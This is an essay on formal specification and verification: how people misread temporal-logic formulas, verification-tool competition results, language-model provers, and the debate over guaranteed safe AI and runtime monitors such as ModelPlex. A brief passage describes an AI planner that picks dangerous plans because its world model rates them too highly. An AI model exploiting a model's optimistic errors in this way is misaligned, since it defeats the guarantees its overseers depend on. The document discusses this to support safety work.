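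Formal proofs can also involve a social process. Mitsch and colleagues cite Flyspeck and the verification of the seL4 operating-system kernel as large proofs that depended on teams. Andrea Asperti, Herman Geuvers and Raja Natarajan revisited the 1979 paper thirty years later and accepted that proof is social, but argued that formal verification can support the social process.

However, a checker confirms only that a proof establishes the theorem as written. It would accept the braking car's safety theorem even with the misprinted test. De Millo and his co-authors also pointed out that somebody has to turn an informal requirement into a formal one, and that this step can't itself be formal. That part of their argument is still correct.

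### Reading the model

To audit a model, a reader mainly needs to know the domain. EU rules normally limit truck drivers to nine hours of driving a day, with a 45-minute break after four and a half hours. The Ink & Switch note says instead that the rules allow nine hours of continuous driving, and that the fleet model therefore includes an 11-hour rest. A model that followed this description would let some trucks arrive 45 minutes earlier than they legally could. No proof about the model would reveal the error, but a haulier who could find the rule in the model would probably notice it at once.

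Whether she can find the mistake depends on the notation. Almost anyone can follow a token through a Petri net diagram from the depot to a customer and back. But the driving rule is a guard on one of the 19 fields that each truck token carries, and the wear rates and breakdown risks are in formulas, so she could understand the whole diagram and still not see the mistake.

Mitsch and colleagues draw hybrid programs as UML activity diagrams, a kind of flowchart that many software engineers already know. They cite an industrial study of safety-critical process control as evidence that UML can convey information even to novices. This evidence is encouraging, but understanding a diagram's structure is much easier than finding a wrong number in it.

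### A formula that readers get wrong

*Eventually, Understanding* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2026) uses the rule "no cookie until the homework is done", which is ¬cookie U homework in LTL. The formula is true if the child does the homework at some moment and gets no cookie before then. It does not restrict what happens afterwards.

People often misread such formulas in one of two ways. Some think that the homework need not happen at all, and others think that the cookie must arrive as soon as it does:

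| What happens | Correct meaning | Homework optional | Cookie guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Homework, with a cookie at that moment | true | true | true |
| Homework, but never a cookie | true | true | false |
| No homework and no cookie, ever | false | true | false |
| A cookie first and homework later | false | false | false |

The third row conflicts most with everyday English. Most parents would say that a child who does no homework and gets no cookie has kept to the rule.

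Misreading a formula can hide a gap in a safety proof. Suppose an engineer assumes ¬open U inspected for every tank, meaning that the tank's valve stays closed until somebody inspects the tank, and that somebody eventually does. A proof that every tank eventually gets an inspection is then trivial. If she reads the assumption only as a ban on opening the valve early, she won't notice that the proof excludes a site where no inspector ever comes.

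### Experiments with LTL

Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues began the study reported in *Little Tricky Logic* (2022) after two of them attended a talk on robot planning. The speaker made a mistake while introducing LTL, and neither he nor the audience, who knew some LTL, noticed. The researchers first collected likely misconceptions from 90 students in a logic course, then tested three more groups on short formulas about coloured lights or a toy locomotive.

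In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later tested other groups, including people at a research symposium on temporal logic and students who had just been introduced to LTL. The last two rows of the table come from this study. The symposium questions also covered LTLf, a version of LTL for runs that end. The groups answered different questions, so small differences between rows mean little.

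| Participants | Wrong when translating formulas into English | Wrong when writing formulas |
|---|---|---|
| 57 logic students | 23% | 47% |
| 29 researchers | 15% | 28% |
| 11 logic students, thinking aloud | 24% | 47% |
| 24 symposium attendees and colleagues | 20% | 34% |
| 24 students new to LTL | 39% | 63% |

Writing formulas was harder than reading them in every group. In the 2022 study, the most common writing error was leaving out "always", which made the formula constrain only the first moment. Half of the 57 students and 9 of the 11 who thought aloud misread "until" as not requiring its second condition to ever hold.

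Another error appeared when people had to write that a red light is on exactly once. Fourteen people, including some at the symposium, gave answers such as

F (red ∧ X G ¬red)

In linear temporal logic, F (red ∧ X G ¬red) means that the light is on at some moment and stays off afterwards, but it may have been on any number of times before. A correct formula for the light being on exactly once is ¬red U (red ∧ X G ¬red). If "red" stood for a dose of a drug, a patient could receive ten doses without violating the first formula.

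### Judging everything a specification allows

Auditing a specification is harder than translating a formula, because the auditor must decide whether every behaviour the specification allows is acceptable. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, gave this task to 62 people, 13 of whom were familiar with formal methods. The specifications were in signal temporal logic (STL), which adds numerical signals and time intervals to LTL's operators.

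Each participant judged 30 cases from a simple game of capture the flag. A case consisted of a map and a specification for one team's plans. The participant had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, some would lose, or no plan could meet it.

On average, participants were right 45% of the time. Half of the specifications were valid, so answering "valid" every time would have scored about 50%. Many participants leaned toward that answer, usually accepting both the valid specifications and those that allowed a loss. In a safety audit, accepting a specification that allows a loss is worse than rejecting a valid one.

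Siu and colleagues showed participants some specifications as formulas, some as indented English and some as decision trees. Participants preferred the English, but the format made no significant difference to their accuracy. People who knew formal methods scored somewhat higher, but were about as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that claimed temporal-logic specifications were interpretable, and found that none had tested this on anyone other than its authors.

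In *STL*, a follow-up study with 55 people, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether drawing example paths would help people judge specifications. Each participant judged ten specifications as "valid" or "invalid", so guessing would average 50%. In two of the groups, participants had to draw three winning paths that met the specification before answering "valid", or a losing one before answering "invalid". In one of these groups, software rejected paths that did not meet the specification.

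| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No drawing required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Drawing | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Drawing with feedback | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not significant. The paths participants drew may explain why drawing helped so little. When a specification allowed a loss, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with paths that satisfied it. These participants apparently understood the constraints but stopped looking once they had found some winning paths. One participant imagined that the robot wanted to be caught and looked for a way to let that happen. A model checker treats nondeterminism the same way, and this is probably the right habit for an auditor.

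Older experiments with Z, another specification language, found similar problems. Siu and colleagues recount that when Rick Vinter and his colleagues tested computer scientists trained in Z, the participants often fell back on habits from everyday language, such as treating a case as relevant because it used the same words as a rule. Years of experience predicted accuracy better than the type of training did. In a later study by Andreas Bollin and a colleague, students in a verification course correctly interpreted Z's symbols 89% of the time, logical implications 79% of the time, and incomplete operations 63% of the time.

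### What small studies can show

These figures are not error rates for real audits. Most participants in the game studies were new to the task, and they worked alone without a model checker. A professional team would have more time and better tools, but it would also face much longer specifications, and intentions far less clear than "win the game".

Studies with small groups can also miss real benefits. Hurley's groups had about 15 people each, not counting those who gave up. A rough calculation from the reported averages and spreads gives a 95% range for the effect of drawing with feedback, from a loss of about 6 percentage points to a gain of about 16, which would be large enough to matter in practice.

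The studies are stronger evidence against the claim that a specification is readable just because every symbol has an exact meaning. Siu's specifications had only 17 to 49 symbols, and the game was simple enough to explain in a few minutes. Hurley and colleagues argue that if people can't easily check such a simple intention, they will probably do worse with harder ones.

The results also suggest that shared misconceptions limit the benefit of adding auditors. Three auditors picked at random from the 11 students who thought aloud would have a 51% chance of all misreading "until" in the same way. The 2022 study found this error in only two of the 29 researchers, although each researcher answered fewer questions. One experienced reader may therefore help more than several additional beginners.

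### Patterns and structured English

If people often write formulas wrongly, one remedy is to give them tested ones. In the late 1990s, Matthew Dwyer, George Avrunin and James Corbett collected 555 specifications and found that 92% matched a small catalogue of patterns, such as "P is false between Q and R". An engineer who wants a train's doors to stay closed between departure and arrival can fill in this pattern instead of writing

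G ((depart ∧ ¬arrive ∧ F arrive) → (¬open U arrive))

The best evidence for patterns comes from two experiments, with 216 participants in total, that Christoph Czepa and Uwe Zdun reported in 2020. Participants understood requirements written as patterns better than the same kinds of requirements written in LTL. This seems to conflict with Siu's result for indented English, but that format kept the structure of the formula and replaced only its symbols, whereas a pattern replaces the whole formula with one familiar idea.

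NASA's FRET (Formal Requirements Elicitation Tool) compiles restricted English into temporal logic. Each requirement names a component and a response, and may add a condition and a deadline, as in "When alarm, the console shall within 10 seconds satisfy answered". The tool adds the "always" that people tend to forget and can show each requirement's meaning as a diagram.

But familiar words can have technical meanings. In the train pattern, "between" applies only if the train eventually arrives, so the pattern allows the doors to open on a train that never arrives. In FRET, "when" refers to the moment a condition becomes true. "When full, the pump shall immediately satisfy off" therefore allows the pump to restart a second later, even if the tank is still full.

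Greenman's students met the same ambiguity in the other direction, when they formalised a sentence about a light that "will turn on". Some wrote that the light is on now or later, and others wrote that it changes from off to on. Both readings are reasonable, and a tool can only make the engineer choose between them. The published evidence for FRET is mainly case studies, which show that engineers can express industrial requirements in it, but not how accurately other people read those requirements.

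### Examples and counterexamples

Example runs let people judge behaviour instead of formulas. *Interactive Explanations for Reinforcement-Learning Agents* (2025) reports that, with a special interface, people with no training in logic did very well at reading and writing LTLf queries about a driving agent. Their mistakes included confusing "behind" with "in front of" and ignoring constraints. But these users were describing particular behaviour, which is easier than judging everything a specification allows.

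A model checker could have found the losing paths in Hurley's game automatically, because "win" has an exact definition there. But in a real audit, nobody may have defined what people want yet. Hurley and colleagues suggest that software could show auditors runs that only just meet the specification and let them decide whether each is acceptable. STL makes this possible because it can measure by how much a run meets a formula. Hurley and colleagues have not yet tested the idea. The drawing experiment suggests that the choice of examples matters a great deal, since showing only good runs can make a bad specification look safe.

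### Translation by language models

Language models can do the writing, where people make the most mistakes. *ReasonSTL* (2026), for instance, translates English into STL. Its benchmark includes an operator for a signal rising past a threshold, which can express the second reading of "will turn on". But the model can't determine from the sentence alone which reading the engineer meant. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) warns that such translations are error-prone and require accurate human supervision, which the experiments above suggest is hard to provide.

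*Intent Formalization* (2026) calls validating specifications a fundamental challenge, because only the user can say whether a specification is correct. One system it describes, TiCoder, shows the user test cases and discards candidates based on which tests the user approves. Human judgment is imperfect, though. In one evaluation, automated metrics found five faulty specifications that human labelling had missed.

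A specification can pass a verifier and still allow many wrong programs, as "the result is a number" does. *Spec-Harness* (2026) therefore also scores specifications using tests and deliberately altered versions. Its scores matched human raters' judgments for 67 of 100 specifications that had passed the verifier. The scores may be useful for ranking candidates, but they are too unreliable to replace an audit.

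*SpecSyn* (2026) reports a more favourable result. Seventeen graduate students rated specifications for 14 program functions and scored those written by a language model about as highly as the reference versions. However, these scores are opinions about clarity and accuracy, and Siu's participants preferred one format to the others without understanding it any better.

Some tools also help people build the model. In the user study of *PAT-Agent* (2025), participants modelled four systems after a 10-minute tutorial. Without the tool, participants with no background in formal methods struggled to produce verifiable models. Those who used it found its structured tables intuitive. The study shows that the tool helps more people produce a formal model, but not that they can tell when the model is wrong.

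A second, independent language model or a set of example runs would be a better test of the formula than asking the language model that wrote it to translate it back into English. If that model uses the everyday meaning of "until" in both directions, the English will match the original requirement even though the formula is wrong.

### Whether expressiveness makes a language harder to read

A language that fits the problem can make a specification much shorter. Greenman, Prasad and their colleagues describe a philosopher who, whenever she wants ice cream, must eat some before it melts. In LTLf, the run can simply end when the ice cream melts, so the requirement is

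G (wants → F eats)

In LTL, runs never end, so the engineer has to add a variable for "melted" and write

¬melted ∧ F melted ∧ G (melted → G melted) ∧ G (melted ∨ (wants → F (eats ∧ ¬melted)))

However, the shorter LTLf formula is easier to read only for someone who remembers how runs end. Participants made 31 errors about the length of a run, such as writing a formula that accepts a run of one state when the requirement needs at least two.

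Restricted languages can force modellers to use encodings that are hard to understand. In the initialized rectangular model of the roof tank, the water can jump instantly from 13 to 19 centimetres. A plumber would take this for a mistake and would need sound abstraction explained to see why it is harmless. A differential equation describes the tank more naturally, but only for readers who know calculus.

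Both a poor language and a rich one can make a model hard to read, so expressiveness and readability do not simply conflict. Mitsch and colleagues propose small languages that use the terms of a particular field and are translated into hybrid programs, which define their exact meaning. A grid operator could then read about lines and generators while a prover worked on the equations. People must also trust the translation, as FRET's "when" illustrates, but engineers can verify it once for the whole language, whereas every new model needs its own audit.

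## Whether worst-case theorems limit practice

People who favour restricted languages and people who favour rich ones accept the same theorems but disagree about what those theorems predict for the models engineers actually write.

Advocates of restricting the language treat undecidability as a warning about computing time, because outside a decidable class no one can guarantee that a proof search will end. Even within such a class, search time can grow exponentially with the size of the model. Models tend to grow, and exponential growth eventually exceeds what any computer can handle.

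The opposing argument is that the hard instances are contrived. Engineers do not design power grids to imitate two-counter machines, and a designer's reason for thinking a system is safe often leads to a short proof. Boolean satisfiability is a precedent. It is NP-complete, so most computer scientists expect every algorithm for it to be very slow on some formulas, yet solvers routinely solve chip-design formulas with millions of variables.

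If the theorems are a good guide to practice, tools should fail mainly on models with the features that make a class undecidable or exponentially hard, and better software should not help much. If the hard instances are contrived, most failures should have ordinary causes, such as a feature missing from the tool or a badly chosen grid, and should become rarer as developers work on them. Tool competitions provide some evidence on which is true.

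### Nonlinear motion

ARCH-COMP is a yearly competition for tools that verify continuous and hybrid systems. Developers run their own tools on shared problems, and the organisers do not rank the results. *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report* (Geretti, Alexandre dit Sandretto and colleagues, 2026) compares six tools on seven problems with nonlinear motion.

In one problem, an automated car follows a planned path despite measurement errors and disturbances. The model has ten state variables and uses sines and cosines, so it lies outside the decidable classes of hybrid automata described earlier. Three tools still verified that the car avoids collisions throughout the manoeuvre, in 32, 152 and 573 seconds.

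The other three failed for ordinary reasons. PRoTECT accepts only polynomials. Ariadne could not yet combine disturbances with control inputs that change in steps. KeYmaera X found a proof, but the final check failed because its developers had introduced a bug while moving it to a new version of its programming language. JuliaReach produced the fastest result, but it does not support disturbances that vary over time. Its developers treated them as unknown constants, which made the claim easier to prove than the benchmark's.

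A second problem describes three chemicals whose concentrations x, y and z always add up to 1. The tools had to keep their computed range for this sum narrower than 0.00001 at the end of a 40-second reaction. The reaction has very fast and very slow parts, which forces numerical tools to take tiny steps. In the hardest of three settings, they needed between 217 seconds and almost two hours. KeYmaera X needed 0.2 seconds, and the same proof covered all three settings, because the rates of change cancel:

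(−αx + βyz) + (αx − βyz − γy²) + γy² = 0

The sum is therefore a differential invariant. This proof doesn't bound the individual concentrations, which the numerical tools also compute. But how hard the question about the sum was clearly depended on finding the right argument, and a theorem about the whole class can't predict that.

### Proofs with and without help

Mitsch, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, test theorem provers with three levels of human help. KeYmaera X proved the following numbers of problems:

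| Problem set | Problems | With a proof script | With hints such as invariants | Without help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small hybrid models | 61 | 60 | 49 | 50 |
| Nonlinear motion | 141 | 101 | 56 | 85 |
| Games | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 |
| Case studies | 8 | 8 | 5 | 5 |

Without help, the tool proved 142 of the 213 problems, or two thirds, within a limit of one minute each (five minutes for the case studies). On nonlinear motion, it proved 85 problems without help in 2026, up from 59 in 2025. Its results with hints look worse because of a change to the interface, which no longer falls back on full automation when a user's own proof step fails. Before that change, the tool proved 96 of the 141 problems with hints.

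The case studies, which cover trains, aircraft and robots, are closer to real projects. Automation solved five of the eight in both years, and Mitsch and colleagues acknowledge that its recent improvements have not yet helped there. With only eight case studies, the true success rate could be anywhere from about 24% to 91%, even if they were a random selection of real projects.

HHLPy proved 103 of the 141 nonlinear problems, the same number as in 2022. For most of the others, its developers have not found a suitable invariant. This could mean that nobody has thought of the right invariant yet, or that the language cannot express it.

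One new example shows that the general theorem may have little bearing on a particular model. A controller switches a tank's valve between three settings, which make the level rise by 10 units per time step, fall by 8 or fall by 10. The level keeps its value when its rate changes, which initialized automata do not allow. The researchers could find no single invariant for the tank's equation, so they split it into three cases and wrote invariants for each. HHLPy then generated more than 690 conditions, and its solvers proved all of them without further help.

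### Models with chance

EasyChair's *ARCH26*, which lists the competition's papers for 2026, contains no report on stochastic models, so the most recent figures come from Abate, Akbarzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *ARCH-COMP25 Category Report*. Several tools tried to prove that the temperatures in a building stay within set limits:

| State variables | Tool | Cells | Time | Best guaranteed probability of safety |
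|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | PRoTECT | none | 2 seconds | 99.9% |
| 4 | IntervalMDP.jl | 1,225 | under 1 second | 8% |
| 4, reduced to 2 | SySCoRe | 4 million | 40 seconds | 97% |
| 7 | IntervalMDP.jl | 4.9 million | 2.2 hours | practically 0% |
| 7, reduced to 2 | SySCoRe | 9 million | 71 seconds | 97% |

PRoTECT searches for barrier certificates, so it needs no cells. SySCoRe first replaces the seven-variable model with a two-variable one and includes the resulting error in its guarantee. It can then use thousands of cells per dimension, while IntervalMDP.jl had only 8 to 15 for the original model.

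However, the rows do not report results for exactly the same problem. PRoTECT's developers switched the heating control off and allowed a wider range of temperatures. The initial temperatures printed for that test also lie outside the printed state space, so at least one of the two must be wrong. For the seven-variable model, the developers of different tools did not agree on which equations were correct.

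The result was worse for a vehicle model with seven variables. IntervalMDP.jl ran for about 31 hours and certified a success probability of zero, because none of the 157,500 grid cells fitted completely inside the target region. A better-placed grid might fix this. Halving the cell width in every dimension would multiply the number of cells by 2⁷ = 128, and the computation would take more than five months if the time per cell stayed the same.

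A model with many variables can still be quick to analyze. One model of a sewage plant is listed with 11 continuous variables, and the task is to compute the probability of an event that happens about once in a million runs. The tool hpnmg did this in 0.1 seconds because the model contains only one random quantity, while simulation tools took between 12 minutes and 2.6 hours. However, hpnmg's result of 9.73 × 10⁻⁷, with an estimated error near 10⁻¹², exceeds the upper bound of 9.15 × 10⁻⁷ from another tool, ProbReach, so the two results can't both be correct for the same model.

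The competition's richest new example models two automated cars changing lanes, each with five continuous variables. It is a general stochastic hybrid system, the kind of automaton that corresponds to an SDCPN. Abate and colleagues report only simulation results for it. In the safest setting, importance splitting gave a collision probability of about 5 × 10⁻⁷, and plain simulation found no collisions. A proven bound would be much stronger evidence than either result.

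### Finite models

QComp compares tools for probabilistic models, most of them with discrete states. Its first edition, in 2019, tested nine tools on 100 problems about basic properties such as the probability of reaching a bad state. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification*, the report on the 2023 edition, describes tools for these basic properties as mature, but calls tool support for LTL, stochastic games and POMDPs "in its infancy". The 2023 comparison used 16 problems for games, three for POMDPs and none for LTL.

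This partly matches the theory, since LTL on MDPs and planning in POMDPs are much harder in the worst case than the basic questions. But researchers have worked on the basic questions for longer, and the competition's results don't distinguish between the two explanations. The results are also three years old.

### What the benchmarks leave out

Tool developers help to choose the benchmarks, so solve rates probably overstate what tools can do on an unfamiliar model. Geretti and colleagues acknowledge that their selection may favour some tools. Every problem in QComp's original benchmark set had to be translatable into one common format, which excluded models the format could not express. In the stochastic category, the organisers added simplified problems for tools that could not handle the originals. The seven-variable vehicle now has a three-variable version, and one of the building models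 is a single room. The simplified problems make it easier to compare tools, but solving one shows only that a tool can handle the model after somebody has simplified it.

Researchers have also been selective about which properties they verify. According to a paper in EasyChair's list, automatic verification of hybrid systems has traditionally focused on safety and reachability. The paper proposes benchmarks with up to ten variables for other temporal requirements.

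Other choices make the tests harder. Organisers include problems like the chemical reaction because they are difficult for numerical tools, and a one-minute limit is short for a proof that might protect a power grid for years.

None of the failures described here can be clearly traced to undecidability. Several come from exponential growth with dimension, which causes serious trouble at just seven variables. For someone choosing a language today, the number of variables and random quantities is therefore probably a better warning sign than whether the class is decidable.

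### Language models that write proofs

These results mostly measure conventional software. Language models can also propose proof steps, and a small checker like the core of KeYmaera X keeps their mistakes out of the finished proof.

Progress has been fastest in pure mathematics. At the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, Google DeepMind's AlphaProof solved three of the five non-geometry problems, with proofs that the proof assistant Lean could check. In April 2025, DeepSeek-Prover-V2 proved about 89% of the test problems in miniF2F, a set of mostly school-level competition problems, but fewer than 50 of 658 problems from the much harder Putnam competition. In July 2025, ByteDance reported that its Seed-Prover could prove more than half of the Putnam problems. These figures are over a year old, and current systems can do better.

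In September 2025, Sergiu Bursuc and colleagues published a large benchmark for program verification. Models had to write a program from a formal specification and prove it correct. Ordinary language models succeeded on 82% of the tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Dafny and Verus pass most proof steps to an automatic solver, while Lean usually needs more of the proof written out. The comparison is rough because the tasks differed between languages, but it suggests that AI provers also benefit from a language with good automation. Most of the programs were short, and production software is a much harder test.

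There is much less evidence for hybrid systems. In 2026, Aditi Kabra and colleagues, including Mitsch and Platzer, proposed a prover for hybrid systems and games that uses language models. Mitsch and colleagues hope that such provers will replace proof scripts that work for only one example, but their 2026 competition did not test any such prover. For systems that also include chance, the closest results are the neural certificates described earlier, which were for systems with at most four state variables. Success on Olympiad problems is weak evidence about either kind of system, since those problems are short and have known solutions.

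### What cheaper search can and cannot do

Search that is easy to run mainly saves the work of finding invariants, cuts and lemmas. A reliable checker makes even a poor prover useful. Suppose a proof needs 100 lemmas and each attempt at a lemma succeeds with probability 10%. Because the checker confirms each lemma separately, the prover needs about 1,000 attempts on average. Without the checker, the chance of getting all 100 right in one go would be 10⁻¹⁰⁰.

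This calculation assumes that somebody has found the right 100 lemmas and that each one is true and provable. If a lemma is false, the prover can run forever, so it makes sense to search for counterexamples, as model checkers do, while the prover runs.

AI provers are algorithms, so the theorems apply to them too. No prover, however fast, can decide every reachability question about hybrid systems, and no sound prover can prove every true claim about them.

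Some provable claims also have extremely long proofs. In a system that includes arithmetic, any limit on proof length that we can compute from the size of a claim will be too low for some provable claims. If a limit were always high enough, a program could decide whether a claim is provable by trying every text up to that length, but no program can decide this in such a system.

Checking can also take a lot of computation, though the 326-step sum-of-concentrations proof is easy to check. A language model can propose a better neural certificate for a noisy system, but it does not reduce the number of cells that a given check needs.

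### ARIA's change of plan

ARIA has changed its programme in response to faster AI progress. It had set aside £18 million to train specialised AI models. Ammann writes in the May 2026 thesis that the programme moved this money to tools for modelling and proof. ARIA also cancelled a planned funding call for cyber-physical applications and is spending £22 million on eight cybersecurity projects that will test whether AI can help produce proofs for production software and hardware.

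Ammann notes that proof effort has historically scaled poorly with system size. She expects AI to change this, though not to find every proof. Finding a closed-form proof that a neural network keeps a power grid stable "may not be tractable", so she suggests training a certificate instead, with AI doing the search and a small trusted checker verifying the result.

This reasoning favours a rich language. If machines do the searching, a modelling language no longer has to guarantee an algorithm for every question, but its proofs and certificates must be easy to check. Restricted languages would remain useful inside the rich one, because when part of a model belongs to a decidable class, an algorithm can settle questions about that part and an AI prover can use the answers as lemmas.

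The argument depends on certificates being far easier to check than to find, as Ammann believes they are. This holds for the chemical reaction but is doubtful for noisy systems with many variables. The cybersecurity projects will also provide little evidence about such systems, because most software has no differential equations. Ammann lists as an open question how quickly AI-assisted proof can spread from cybersecurity to other fields.

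### A test that could settle the dispute

In a fair test, the tool developers would not choose the problems. Engineers who run power grids, water networks or hospitals could write the models and safety claims before anyone runs a prover on them, and include some claims they know to be false. The problems would have to stay secret until the test, because published benchmarks and their proof scripts may be in a language model's training data.

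One team would write each model in a rich language, and another would write the best version it could in a restricted one. The organisers would then record how many of the original claims each version can express, how many the tools settle correctly within a fixed budget, and how many hours of expert work this takes. They would also have to repeat the test on larger models, such as those with two, four and eight connected tanks, to see how fast the computation and expert work grow. With 200 randomly chosen claims, the margin of error for a solve rate would be about 7 percentage points.

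If AI provers settled nearly as many claims in the rich language as in the restricted one, without needing steeply more computation for larger models, undecidability would be a poor reason to restrict the language. The case for restriction would be much stronger if claims that algorithms settled in the restricted language stayed open for years in the rich one.

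## Whether a proof about a model holds in the world

A faster prover does not make a model more accurate. The gas supplier's proof that the relief valve never opens held for the plain Petri net, but the valve could open once the model included pressure. Advocates of rich languages conclude that a proof about a poor model proves little. Advocates of simple ones reply that a rich model has more parameters to get wrong and fewer people who can check them. If each parameter independently has a 99% chance of being right, a model with 20 parameters has an 82% chance of being entirely right, and one with 200 has a 13% chance.

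But this calculation counts only the assumptions that the modeller wrote down. A modeller who leaves out pressure is also assuming that pressure does not matter, and an auditor who reads the parameters one by one will not find that assumption. Parameters also differ in how specific they are. "The household draws between zero and ten litres a minute" is far more likely to be true than "the household draws 4.2 litres a minute".

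### The critics' case

Critics of guaranteed safe AI doubt that any language could make models of biology, people or open environments accurate enough for strong guarantees. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory used a formal tool to check the design of its landing-navigation computer exhaustively. Their proof covered the computer's logic, but not the descent through the atmosphere or possible transistor defects.

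In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintained a widely used software-testing library, argues that a world model only shifts the problem to showing that the model matches reality. He would rather engineers spent the time working out directly what could go wrong. His example is a proposal that DNA synthesis machines should prove each sequence safe for humans. He thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology, since much of the genetic material in the human body is still unidentified.

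Simulation is far from filling the gap. In 2022, researchers at the University of Illinois simulated 20 minutes of one minimal cell's life. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, and a disease can take years to develop. Open environments are difficult for a different reason. Someone modelling a car in traffic may not know how many other road users there are, let alone what they intend.

### Limiting what the model must predict

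Some defenders answer that a model can be accurate without being exact. To infect a person, a virus needs a protein that gets it into a human cell. A verifier could compare every protein that a sequence codes for with every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might allow entry. It would also reject some useful gene therapies, as one would expect from a sound abstraction. But the abstraction is sound only if harm requires entering cells this way. A sequence could also cause harm by coding for a toxin or by being inserted into human DNA with gene-editing tools.

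Other defenders would leave the biology out of the proof. A safety board would approve a list of sequences, and engineers would prove that the machine makes nothing else. They would need a model of the machine and of anyone who might tamper with it, but not of the human body. This proof is much easier to believe than one about disease, but it guarantees much less, because the machine will make a harmful sequence if the board approves it.

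Limiting the domain works best where the science is well understood. Defenders suggest power grids and supply chains, and concede that chatbots are a poor fit because natural language is too open-ended for a formal definition of safety. They mostly agree with the critics about people and open environments.

Dalrymple and colleagues also point out that every approach to AI safety relies on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these explicit so regulators can challenge them. This is a good reason to prefer a written model to a hidden one, but it does not show that the written model is accurate or help with anything the modeller forgot to include.

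Their boldest reply is that an AI system capable of threatening humanity would have to predict the world well enough to carry out complicated plans reliably, so sufficiently accurate models must be possible. But people may not be able to obtain such a model, because the system's knowledge may be in a network that nobody can audit. The system also needs only one plan that works, and can adjust it along the way, whereas a safety proof has to rule out every such plan.

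### A small error in every step

Dalrymple and colleagues also want to include uncertainty in the model, so that the guarantee reflects how reliable the model is. In their simplest example, a policy provably meets its specification for n steps, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε in each step. The policy should then meet the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, this gives:

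| Steps | Guaranteed probability |
|---|---|
| 10 | 99.0% |
| 100 | 90.5% |
| 1,000 | 36.8% |
| 10,000 | 0.005% |

A controller that makes ten decisions a second makes 1,000 in 100 seconds. A 99% guarantee over that time allows the model to be wrong at most about once in 100,000 decisions.

The bound is often too pessimistic because it assumes that every error in the model leads to harm. If only one error in a hundred does, the figure for 1,000 steps rises from 37% to about 99%. Errors also tend to occur together. Suppose there is a 0.1% chance that the engineer used data for the wrong pump. The model is then wrong in every step or in none, so although each step has a 0.1% chance of error, the guarantee holds with 99.9% probability for any number of steps.

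The bound can also be too optimistic. It is valid only if the chance of an error in the next step, given no error so far, stays at or below ε. Suppose a fault occurs exactly once in every 1,000 steps, at a random moment. Before the run starts, each step has a 0.001 probability of containing the fault, but the probability for the next step rises as the run continues without it, and no run of 1,000 steps avoids it. The same error rate per step is therefore compatible with a 99.9%, 37% or zero chance of completing 1,000 steps without error.

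Somebody also has to justify the value of ε. By the rule of three, it takes about 3,000 independent steps without an error to support an ε of 0.001 at 95% confidence, and about 300,000 to support 0.00001. These steps must come from the conditions in which the system will work, but Dalrymple and colleagues themselves expect powerful AI to create unprecedented situations, and advise assuming that conditions will change.

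The premise is least reliable when an AI system uses the model to search for plans. *Towards Safe World Models* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a review of learned world models, notes that optimisation can favour actions whose outcomes the model predicts too optimistically. Suppose a plan picked at random has a 0.1% chance of being dangerous but rated excellent by the model. A planner that compares 1,000 random plans has a 63% chance of encountering at least one such plan. If it does, it will probably choose that plan because of the high rating.

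One remedy is to let the system run for a limited time and verify it again before it continues. The guarantee for a ten-step period is 99%, but over a hundred such periods in a row it falls back to 37%, unless the engineers use what they observe to correct the model between periods.

### Checking the model while the system runs

A guarantee proved about a model holds for the real system only if the model is right. A monitor can check part of that condition, so there is reason to monitor even a system that comes with a guarantee. Platzer remarks that renaming the file for a proved model of a bouncing ball to "car" would not make any car safer. ModelPlex, a method he developed with Mitsch, is meant to connect a proof to the real system it describes.

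ModelPlex uses a dL model to derive a formula that compares two successive sets of measurements. The formula is true only if the model allows the system to get from the first set to the second, and KeYmaera X proves that the formula checks this correctly. One monitor checks each controller decision before it reaches the brakes or motors, and a safe fallback takes over if the model does not allow the decision. Another monitor checks whether the physical system moved as the model allows.

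Platzer's model of the ball assumes that it loses no energy when it bounces. Its monitor requires, among other things, that

2g(x⁺ − x) = v² − (v⁺)²

where x and v are the height and velocity at one measurement, x⁺ and v⁺ are the values at the next, and g is the acceleration due to gravity. Suppose somebody drops a ball from 5 metres, with g rounded to 10, and the second measurement comes just after the bounce. The left-hand side is −100, so the ball must leave the ground at 10 m/s. A real ball might leave at 8 m/s, which makes the right-hand side −64, and the check fails.

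Yet the real ball still meets the specification that it never rise above its starting height. The modeller assumed more than the proof needed. If the model lets the ball keep any share of its speed, from none to all, the modeller can prove the same safety claim, and real balls fit the model much better. A proof may therefore hold in the world more often if its model assumes less. This favours a language that can express ranges and unknown choices over one that only allows more detail.

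ModelPlex monitors are formulas over exact real numbers, which processors cannot handle in general. Another tool, VeriPhy, translates the monitors into machine code and proves that the translation preserves safety.

Even a correct monitor may raise the alarm too late. Suppose the road is icy, so the car at the red light can brake at only 2 m/s², while the model assumes 4. While the car accelerates, its motion fits the model, so the monitor detects nothing wrong. If the car is travelling at 10 m/s and starts to brake 12.5 metres before the line, the monitor detects the error at the next measurement, but no fallback can stop the car in time, and it crosses the line at about 7 m/s. On ice, it needed 25 metres to stop. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore want backup systems to use world models with weaker assumptions than the main system's model.

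Faulty sensors can also cause a monitor to miss unsafe behaviour. If the car's position sensor always reads 5 metres too far back, every change in position still fits the equations, and the car may stop 5 metres past the line without triggering an alarm. ModelPlex has an extension for uncertain measurements, but the modeller must make assumptions about the size of the error.

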